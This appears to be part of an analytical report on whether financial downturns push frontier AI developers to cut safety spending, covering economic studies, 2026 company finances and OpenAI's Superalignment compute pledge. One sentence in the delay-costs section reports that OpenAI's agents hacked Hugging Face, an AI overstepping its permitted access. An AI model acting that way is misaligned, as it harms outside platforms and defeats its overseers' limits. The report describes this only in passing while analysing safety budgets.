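- Airlines: Golbe found little relationship between profits and safety. Nancy Rose, in 1990, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among small carriers. Wayne Talley and Philip Bossert found that more profitable airlines spent more on maintenance, but that maintenance spending had no significant relationship with accidents.
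- Trucking: Randolph Beard found a significant link between a company's finances and its safety. Cohn and Wardlaw add that the firms investors valued more highly had fewer violations at roadside inspections.
- Nuclear power: Jonathan Feinstein used bond ratings to measure the financial strength of plant owners and found no evidence that it affected safety.

Studies that found no effect of money on safety could have missed one, because airlines crash so seldom that chance differences between carriers could hide even a large effect. Researchers also measured financial strength in different ways. When they did find an effect, it was often among the financially weaker companies in an industry. Georges Dionne and colleagues, whom Cohn and Wardlaw cite, found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

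The findings conflict most sharply on debt. Golbe and Filer studied 5,492 safety inspections at 793 plants in 13 US industries between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies did better in the inspections, which fits most later work. But companies with more debt also generally did better, the opposite of what Cohn and Wardlaw found.

Debt could improve safety in principle. It may force managers to run the company with more discipline, and since bankruptcy is expensive, managers close to it might take extra care to avoid an accident that would cause it. Cohn and Wardlaw, however, think their findings differ from Golbe and Filer's because of the method. They object that Golbe and Filer's study uses a small sample, does not fully account for lasting differences between companies, and counts rule violations instead of injuries.

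Golbe and Filer acknowledge the last problem. Lenders like assets they can inspect and seize, so a company in debt may favour safety equipment over less visible precautions such as training. Because safety rules at the time mostly covered equipment, such a company could pass more inspections without being any safer. An AI developer could likewise keep running the tests that outsiders ask to see and cut the rest.

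The injury studies deserve more weight than the older inspection and accident studies because they cover far more events, and the best of them use changes in cash that the firm did not choose. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite two studies with results consistent with theirs. One found more product recalls at US firms with more debt, and the other found more deaths in Chinese coal mines whose owners had more debt.

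### Research budgets

An AI safety team is more like a research group than a guard on a machine, so other industries' research spending may be a better guide than their injury rates to how AI safety budgets change in a downturn.

The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues followed French firms from 1993 to 2004. Among firms that could borrow freely, research took up a larger share of investment in slumps, when there was less to gain from expanding production. Among firms short of credit, the share fell sharply in recessions and did not recover to the same extent in good years. This is the same split as in the mines, but here a temporary shortage of credit could also leave research permanently smaller.

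James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen studied US high-tech companies around the 1990s boom. They found that research spending at young companies rose and fell with cash flow and with money raised from selling shares, but found no such link at mature companies.

Companies can sometimes cut research spending without harm. A study by Sudheer Chava and colleagues, cited by Chatterjee and colleagues, found that companies that break a loan condition tend to spend less on research afterward without producing less innovation, so some of the money had evidently been wasted. Safety research may involve waste too, but it would be harder to find because managers cannot count averted disasters the way they count new products.

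All three studies measure research as a whole, so their measures would show no change if a developer held its total research spending steady through a downturn while moving people from safety to the next product.

### What carries over to AI developers

The direction of the cash effect probably holds for frontier AI developers too. It appeared in three separate shocks to US firms and among sister mines, and its simple mechanism is not specific to factories. A developer that loses access to capital while its models still sell well is in much the same position as a firm in the 2007 credit crunch, so there is good reason to expect some pressure on its safety work.

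The evidence on slumps in sales is less clear. Mines became safer when prices fell, partly because they stopped digging in dangerous places. A developer with fewer customers might likewise have less reason to rush out a new model, or it might rush one out to win customers back. A mine doesn't need to win customers back, because it can sell all it produces at the world price.

The size of these effects is little help in predicting whether an AI developer would cut its safety budget by 5% or by half. Injuries rose by a few per cent in most of the studies and by 12% in the study of profit targets, but none of the studies measured how much firms had cut their safety spending. A company that drops its least useful precautions first could cut its safety budget by a third and see only a small rise in injuries.

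Ordinary companies also have a stronger reason than AI developers to restore safety spending after a cut, since they bear more of the cost of their accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury lowers a firm's value by about $99,000. The settings where Caskey and Ozel found a weaker effect suggest ways to put similar pressure on AI developers. For instance, a government that refused to buy from developers with poor safety records would give them a reason to keep funding safety in a bad quarter.

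The effects of safety cuts may also take longer to appear at an AI developer than in the mines. The effect on mine injuries appeared within a single quarter, so a manager who cut too much could find out and change course. If a developer closes a team that studies whether future models might deceive their users, it may not see the harm until it has trained several more models, and by then the researchers will have gone elsewhere.

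The hardest problem is that catastrophes are too rare to compare statistically. Investigators can sometimes connect one to a budget decision afterwards. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. But a single case cannot show how many other companies left worn valves in place without an explosion.

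Cohn and Wardlaw could detect a change of 2% or 3% because they had data on thousands of workplaces, most of which had injuries every year. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. They would cause one every 200 years on average. If financial pressure raised the risk by 12%, as much as injuries rose at companies that barely met their profit targets, the average wait would fall to about 179 years. No record of past accidents could reveal that difference.

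## Do frontier AI developers' finances resemble those of ordinary firms?

Frontier developers differ financially from the firms in the injury studies and from one another. In mid-2026 Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned and relied on investors to cover its losses. Google and Meta pay for AI with profits from advertising and their other businesses, and xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX. A cash shortage would therefore affect each company's safety budget in a different way.

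The Anthropic figures in the table come from the amended prospectus it filed on November 2, 2026, and from reports on its listing, including The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited. OpenAI is private, and its quarterly figures are also unaudited. They come from investor documents described by the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's commitments is older and comes from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

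| Developer | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Operating result | Cash | Commitments, mostly for computing | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | $0.6bn loss | $131.8bn on September 30, plus about $105bn from its listing in November | $895.4bn | Customers, sales of shares |
| OpenAI | $10bn | $10.9bn loss, before $2.6bn of pay in shares | No public figure | $1.4tn in December 2025 | Customers, private funding rounds |
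| Google | Within Alphabet's accounts | Within Alphabet's accounts | More than Anthropic in June | Within Alphabet's accounts | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Within Meta's accounts | Within Meta's accounts | Less than Anthropic in June | Within Meta's accounts | Advertising |
| xAI | Within SpaceX's accounts | Within SpaceX's accounts | SpaceX raised $85.7bn in June | Within SpaceX's accounts | SpaceX's other businesses, sales of shares, rent from Anthropic |

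### Anthropic's accounts, line by line

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% came from businesses that pay by usage. Five customers supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users.

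Computing power cost $8.9bn, or 55% of revenue. A year earlier it had cost twice as much as the company earned. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that running Claude for paying customers took $2.4bn of the total, while at least $5.9bn went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. (Kahn gives $9.7bn for research computing alone. That is more than the whole computing bill, so it probably includes researchers' salaries.)

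Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693m, down from $2.1bn a year earlier. It lost about $1.7bn in the first quarter and made a profit of $974m in the second. Its costs included pay in shares and charitable donations, neither of which used cash. Without those two items, Anthropic reported a half-year profit of $1.6bn.

Anthropic's $80.7bn net loss is the least useful figure for judging what the company can afford, because $72.4bn of it was a non-cash revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments.

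Cash flow is the most useful figure for this comparison. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9bn more than they paid out, compared with a $1.5bn outflow in the first half of 2025. In June it had about $132bn in cash and easily sold investments, which Muppidi and Hirsch report earned more than $1bn of interest in six months. By thezvi's count, Anthropic had raised $141bn since it was founded and still had $131bn. It held about $25m for each of the 5,300 employees it had at the end of September.

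Anthropic's revenue grew 47% to $17.0bn in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second, and the company made an operating loss of $567m. It attributed the loss mainly to $5bn of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and $2bn of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thought the company might return to profit for a quarter or two and then make losses again, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

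In autumn 2026, Anthropic had little reason to cut safety work for lack of cash. The opportunity-cost effect was probably much stronger. Anthropic said it had too little computing power to meet customer demand, and it was paying extra to get more. Its position was closer to that of a gold mine when gold prices are high than to that of a firm in the 2007 credit crunch.

### How much has Anthropic promised to pay?

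Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its commitments run to 2045. Journalists published at least six totals for these contracts between September and November 2026, and the totals differ mainly in what they count.

The earliest total was in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports. Several more totals followed the public filing in October, including one by Fortune that UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports. Anthropic gave its own total in the November amendment, which Reuters covers in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

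| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | Kahn | Contracts for cloud computing |
| At least $518bn | CNA | Deals with six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
| $542bn to $567bn | UA.News | $417bn of agreements, plus $125bn to $150bn of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750bn | Kahn | Cloud contracts plus leases of chips |
| Up to $807bn | Muppidi and Hirsch | The contracts listed in the October prospectus, at their maximum |
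| $895.4bn | The Standard | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September 30 |

The $518bn consists of $111.1bn for Google's cloud, $110bn for Amazon's, $31.4bn for Microsoft's, $161.2bn to lease Broadcom equipment, up to $84.5bn for xAI and about $20bn for AMD. Anthropic must pay nearly all of the first four amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Those four amounts make up 80% of the total, the same share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

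The $475bn is smaller because it excludes the Broadcom leases. It includes contracts with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, and a larger deal with SpaceX. Adding the Broadcom leases, the $20bn for AMD and up to $150bn for Google's chips brings the total to $806bn. The New York Times probably reached its $807bn this way, though it did not publish the sum in this form. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the $807bn as fixed liabilities, because the figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

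Anthropic's own total of $895.4bn excludes the Google chips and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price, so it must include roughly $250bn of contracts that the earlier totals did not include. Much of this is probably for data centres where Anthropic leases computing capacity directly, since UA.News reports that it began signing those contracts around September 30.

Between half and seven-eighths of the $895.4bn is probably non-cancellable. The four largely fixed contracts now total about $424bn, because the Google contract has grown. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly $450bn for non-cancellable cloud agreements, although the contracts it lists add up to nearly $500bn. The upper estimate of $775bn excludes only the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5bn, which Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice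 from 2027.

Anthropic has $69.8bn due in the 12 months after September 30, and $447.5bn due before the end of 2030. It had $131.8bn in September and received about $79.4bn from its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A $26bn sale of shares to its suppliers brought the total to about $237bn, before fees and taxes.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's cash would last nearly four years if revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of $68bn a year and the company signed no new contracts and raised no more money. Judging by its published margins, its cash costs other than computing ran at no more than about $25bn a year in the third quarter. It would burn about $27bn in the first year and then, as the bigger contracts began, about $73bn a year. If revenue halved, its cash would last a little over two and a half years.

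Few start-ups have nearly that much time. But the calculation also shows that cutting staff, in safety or elsewhere, would help little in the end. Even if Anthropic could cut its other costs to zero without losing a customer, it would still burn $48bn a year from the second year on. It would have to raise more money, renegotiate its contracts or find more customers.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had revenue of $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 and operating costs of about $20.9bn, excluding shares given to staff. Revenue had grown by almost half since the second quarter, yet the loss rose from $10.1bn to $10.9bn. Including the shares, the third-quarter loss was $13.5bn. 金融界 cautions that neither the $10.9bn nor the $13.5bn is the company's cash burn. The $10.9bn figure is the better starting point for estimating it because pay in shares uses no cash.

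In November OpenAI raised $11bn, the first part of a round of up to $20bn, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The full $20bn would cover less than six months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though how long OpenAI can keep operating also depends on the cash it already had. It has postponed its IPO until 2027, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so it can't soon raise money on the stock market as Anthropic did.

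The long-term figures are older and less certain. In December 2025 OpenAI was forecasting a 2028 operating loss of $74bn, about three-quarters of its expected revenue. It also had computing commitments of $1.4tn, 70 times the $20bn revenue run rate it expected to reach by the end of 2025. Anthropic's $895.4bn is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The two ratios come from different dates and probably from different ways of counting, so they are only a rough guide to which company has taken the bigger risk.

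A shortage of capital would hurt OpenAI more than a modest fall in sales. If it lost a fifth of its revenue and its costs stayed the same, its quarterly loss would rise by $2bn, or 18%. If investors stopped supplying money, it would have to cover its entire $10.9bn quarterly loss from its reserves. Theory also predicts safety cuts most clearly when capital is scarce but sales hold up, and OpenAI looks the most exposed of the five developers to that kind of downturn.

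In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). This suggests that a company may abandon a stated preference when it needs revenue. It is weak evidence about safety, though, because adding advertisements to a chatbot is very different from dropping a safety test.

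### Google, Meta and xAI

Google can pay its safety researchers from its advertising profits even if its AI models have a bad quarter. Google and Meta resemble the metal mines that became safer when other mines with the same owner earned more.

A downturn in one of a parent company's businesses can also lead to cuts in its others, as happened at the oil producers when the oil price fell. A slump in advertising could lead Google or Meta to cut AI safety work while demand for AI was still growing. A large parent can also lose interest in AI. Meta could shrink its AI work and remain profitable, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business to fall back on.

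Safety work at these two companies is therefore less exposed to a downturn in AI alone than safety work at an independent developer, but it is no better protected from a general recession. Their protection from an AI downturn was also weakening in 2026, when AI spending exceeded operating cash flow at most of the giant US cloud companies.

xAI's position is stranger, because its parent earns a great deal of money from a rival. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month for computing power, with either side free to leave at 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two had enlarged the deal. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December, according to the prospectus that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns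 of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes. That is $37bn a year.

Anthropic's rent gives SpaceX money for xAI that does not depend on xAI's own sales. But if customers left the whole industry, Anthropic would have good reason to cancel, and SpaceX would lose the rent just as xAI was losing customers.

The deal also makes it possible to calculate the opportunity cost of xAI's safety tests from a contract, whereas most firms can only guess at theirs. SpaceX stated in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it can use its computing power for its own AI or provide some of it to other companies. If Anthropic will take all the chips that SpaceX can spare, every chip that xAI uses for a safety test costs SpaceX, its parent, some rent.

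### Fixed costs, as at an airline

Anthropic has promised to pay for most of its chips whether or not customers use them, much as an airline has to pay for its planes whether or not it fills the seats. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners. If a customer left, Anthropic could save at most the 19 cents straight away, because it would still have to pay for most of the chips it uses to serve customers. It would therefore lose at least 81 cents of cash for every dollar of lost sales.

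Its customers have committed to far less. In June they had contracts for about $10.8bn of future services, according to Kahn, or about 1.2% of the $895.4bn that Anthropic had committed to spend by November. Anthropic has been trying to close the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment. It acknowledges in the prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

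Anthropic has some room to cut costs. It spent $5bn on short-term computing power in the third quarter, nearly 30% of its revenue. If demand fell, it could let those contracts run out and save about as much as it would lose from a 30% drop in sales. From 2027 it could also end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, though the short-term figure may already include that contract.

Once a developer has no other room to cut, it has to save on salaries, outside evaluators and anything else it can stop. Fixed costs therefore make the safety work that depends on this spending more exposed than it would be at a firm that can shrink all its costs together.

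An AI developer can use idle chips to run safety tests, whereas an airline can't use empty seats to inspect its engines. After a fall in demand, the safety researchers who keep their jobs might therefore get computing time more easily than they did in the boom. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool that it can move between research, product development and customers, so nothing technical would stop it from giving idle chips to safety researchers. But managers would have to choose safety research over training a better model to win customers back.

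### Funding from share sales, as at a young biotech company

A young biotech company may test a drug for years before it has anything to sell, and it pays for the tests largely by selling shares. OpenAI already has large sales, but it similarly needs investors to believe in revenue that is years away. Anthropic also needed this until recently, and could again when its larger contracts begin.

Selling shares avoids some of the dangers that economists have found with debt. Shareholders can't demand their money back, and unlike lenders, they don't usually gain new powers when a company narrowly misses a financial target. In the injury studies, the effects of a cash shortage were concentrated in firms with substantial debt, so a developer funded by shares is less exposed in this respect.

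Commitments to buy computing power weaken that advantage, because a company that fails to pay can end up in court or bankruptcy, much as it would with a loan. They are not quite as bad as debt of the same size, because each payment to Google or Amazon buys computing power that the company may be able to sell, whereas a loan repayment buys nothing new. This difference largely disappears if nobody wants that computing power.

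Research budgets at companies that depend on share sales rise and fall with investors' willingness to buy, as they did at young US high-tech firms around the 1990s boom. This makes safety research at OpenAI more exposed than research at a mature company. Anthropic has more protection for now, because it sold its shares before it needed the money. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the sale came during a lull in IPOs, when soaring bond yields had made investors more cautious.

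Anthropic planned to use the money from the offering for general corporate purposes, including operating expenses, equipment and computing, according to Republic World's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft Among Seven Firms Committing USD 26 Billion To Anthropic*. The money can pay for safety salaries, which are operating expenses, but none of it is set aside for safety, and no investor has bought shares on the condition that it pay for those salaries.

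In most countries a biotech company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has seen the results of its trials, and this difference from AI developers matters more than how either raises money. A biotech that stopped its trials to save cash would have no product to sell. An AI developer can often release a model after less testing than its researchers wanted, so its safety work is easier to cut than a drug company's, even if both rely on the same kind of investor.

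### Suppliers who are also investors

Ordinary firms sometimes get credit from their suppliers, but their suppliers rarely own as much of them as Anthropic's do. At the IPO price, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100bn. In a share sale alongside the IPO, Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy another $10bn; AMD, $2.5bn; Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, $1bn each; and the chip maker TSMC, $500m, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. Google's purchase covered part of an investment it had already committed to, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

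Some of that money will go back to the companies that supplied it. Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can pay for purchases of its own products and make demand look stronger than it is. Anthropic's funding from suppliers is fairly small compared with its bills. Google's $10bn investment is about a twelfth of the $121.3bn that Anthropic has promised to spend on Google's cloud.

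If only one developer gets into trouble, having suppliers that are also investors probably makes its safety budget less exposed. Google would lose both a customer and part of its investment if Anthropic failed, so it has more reason than an ordinary supplier to let Anthropic pay late or to buy more of its shares.

In an industry-wide downturn, the same links make things worse, because suppliers would be short of cash themselves and their shares in developers would be losing value. In autumn 2025 Alphabet reported $10.7bn in gains on its investments, in part from Anthropic, and Amazon reported a $9.5bn gain from Anthropic alone, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Microsoft's profit fell by $3.1bn because of OpenAI's losses. A crash would turn gains like Alphabet's and Amazon's into losses. These are paper gains and losses, but a company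 that has just reported a large loss on AI may be less willing to invest more in it.

Tight credit can also reach developers through their suppliers. In October 2026 a group of banks and investors announced a $63bn arrangement to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). If lenders withdrew from deals like this, a developer with plenty of cash could still end up with fewer chips than it expected. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may not get all the capacity in its contracts if partners can't raise the money for chips. Customers would then be competing with safety researchers for a smaller supply, so the opportunity cost of safety computing would rise during a financial downturn, an effect that had no equivalent at the metal mines.

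### Founders and trustees in control

Unlike shareholders at most listed companies, Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out directors who spend too much on something that earns no profit. Its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, through a special share that gives them no extra claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company and should have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

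Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty makes it easier to defend safety spending that reduces profit, but it doesn't require the company to spend any particular amount.

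The arrangement should make safety spending less exposed to pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts, because Anthropic's founders can miss a forecast without losing their jobs. The suppliers who bought $26bn of shares cannot vote against them, because those shares are non-voting. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over how fast it trains and releases models. In his view, the IPO had put the company in a stronger position to resist such pressure.

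That promise was made when money was plentiful, and the checks behind it have limits. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. He sees the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Employees might well favor safety, since many joined because of it, but they and the founders also own shares and would lose a lot of money in a long fall in the price. Thezvi also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, so control of the votes has not freed it from competition.

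Concentrated control also makes it harder to predict a developer's behavior from studies of ordinary firms. The founders can protect safety work for longer than a normal board could, but outside shareholders also can't stop them from cutting it. Only the Trust's directors could try to prevent a cut.

If Anthropic ran out of money, new investors or lenders could insist on cuts as a condition of rescuing it. The founders could use their votes to refuse, but would then have to find the money somewhere else.

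## What does safety work cost a developer, and could outsiders see a cut?

The most informative public figure on safety spending at a frontier developer covers only one company's computing power for one week. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

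Anthropic's prospectus doesn't appear to report safety spending separately. Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes a September draft in which the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The company said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, but did not disclose how much went to safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which covers the public version from October, gives a figure for computing and infrastructure but none for safety.

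### What 6% might mean in dollars

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's research computing cost at least $5.9bn in the first half of 2026. If safety work took 6% of that, it cost about $350m, or $0.7bn a year. That would be 4% of total computing costs, close to the 5% that Gan assumed, and 2% of operating costs.

Salaries would add $0.5bn if one in ten of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked on safety and each cost $1m a year. The one-in-ten share and the $1m are invented numbers. The total would then be $1.2bn, or between 3% and 4% of operating costs.

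The true cost could be higher. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. One week in July may also not be typical, since a big test before a release could raise safety's share for a few days.

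Another figure from the same post, 12%, is too uncertain to use because the press has reported it in three incompatible ways. Soni and Business Today write that safety took 12% of the computing used for research done by AI. EconoTimes writes that AI-driven research took 12% of all research computing, which would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work.

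### Staff, grants and outside assessments

Developers disclose even less about safety staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people who work on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't say how large they were.

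OpenAI disclosed a $2m grant budget for outside research on AI and mental health. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, had promised to invest at least $1bn in the year from March 2026. A core focus was "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. OpenAI did not say how much of the $1bn would go to AI resilience and how much to health, the foundation's other main area. The money is the foundation's own, so outsiders can learn little from it about what the company spends.

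The index uses 37 indicators, none of which measures a company's spending on its own safety work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims, and that it can't assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. A grade may therefore fall because a company has done less or because it has disclosed less. xAI's overall grade fell from D to F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but this does not prove that it had none.

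### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

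One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose it had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The promise could have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, 5,000 a year, or 1,000 or 2,000 a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. In each case, the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had a million chips, 20,000 of them would be 2% of the total.

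OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra chips between reviews. The sources said that the team's allocation was far below the pledge, that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests, and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals.

Five sources said that the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman then returned. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. The other co-leader, Jan Leike, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month, so the team could not receive the missing chips later. The company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

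The sources were anonymous, but Leike's public statement supports the main point. The sources described competition for chips inside the company and did not mention a shortage of cash. The episode therefore fits the opportunity-cost effect better than the cash effect, and it suggests that safety work can lose resources without a downturn.

A lower figure for the team's actual share of compute, 1% to 2%, appears in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which attributes it to a New Yorker investigation. The summary leaves out who calculated the figure and whether it is a share of OpenAI's 2023 computing power or of a later, larger total, so it can't be compared with the pledge.

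### A third of research budgets

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors proposed a much higher share, calling on large AI companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

On the rough figures above, a third of Anthropic's research computing would cost $3.9bn a year, more than five times the estimated $0.7bn. The real gap may be smaller, because the proposal includes salaries and covers ethical use as well as safety. A budget that large would also be more tempting to cut in a downturn, because saving several billion dollars a year would noticeably extend a developer's runway, while ending safety work at its present size would extend it very little.

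### What does a delay cost?

When a developer holds back a model, it loses sales that never appear in its accounts. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Ghaffary reports that OpenAI had also paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One such pause, announced in August, lasted two weeks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

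OpenAI's later sales suggest roughly how much a missing model could cost. Its November run rate of $50bn was reportedly about 20% below target, a gap worth about $1bn a month. The slow launch of GPT-6.2 may explain most of that gap. But if the shelving caused even a tenth of it, OpenAI lost about $100m a month in sales, as much as the whole safety budget estimated for Anthropic above.

A developer loses the most revenue from a late release when rivals have a better model. Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue, according to Wang and Soni. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. Some customers who leave during a delay may never return.

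Pausing a training run has a different cost, because the company still has to pay for the idle chips. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's research computing cost about $230m a week. During a boom, a company with more demand than capacity can use the idle chips to serve customers and recover some of the money. In a slump, it may not have enough customers to do this, which would make the same pause more expensive.

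A company with weak sales may therefore worry more about delays than about the modest sum it could save on safety salaries. Releasing a model early could bring back customers and can also help before a funding round. Some analysts told Reuters that valuations in the industry can change with each release.

But customers who are cutting their own spending may not pay much for a new model, and a badly behaved one could drive them away.

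OpenAI's 2026 decisions show that a leading developer will give up some revenue for safety in good times, but not whether it would do so in a downturn. When OpenAI paused training and shelved Astra, AI shares had not yet begun their October fall, investors were still generous, and the company was already selling its older GPT-6 Astra.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes delays that the developers did not choose. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's revenue grew in both the second and third quarters, so a fast-growing company can survive a delay of a few weeks, but the same delay would be more dangerous for a company whose sales are shrinking.

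### How could an outsider notice a cut?

A developer could shorten its safety tests and release a model a month earlier without reducing any expense that investors can see. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, all of which can be misleading.

| Sign | Why it might worsen without a cut | Why it might look fine despite a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety staff | AI agents take over some of the work | Researchers keep their jobs but lose their chips |
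| Less time for evaluation | Automated tests run faster | The company keeps the schedule but runs fewer tests |
| Shorter system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests | The model is only a small update | The company copies text from earlier cards |
| Fewer publications | The company keeps useful results secret | Papers report work from months earlier |
| More departures | Rivals offer better pay | Nobody else is hiring |

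Headcount can be a misleading measure of safety spending, as OpenAI's Superalignment team shows. The team had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, so outsiders counting its staff would not have seen that the company had reportedly refused its requests for computing power. OpenAI then reassigned the remaining members within the company, so a count of total employees would not have shown that change either.

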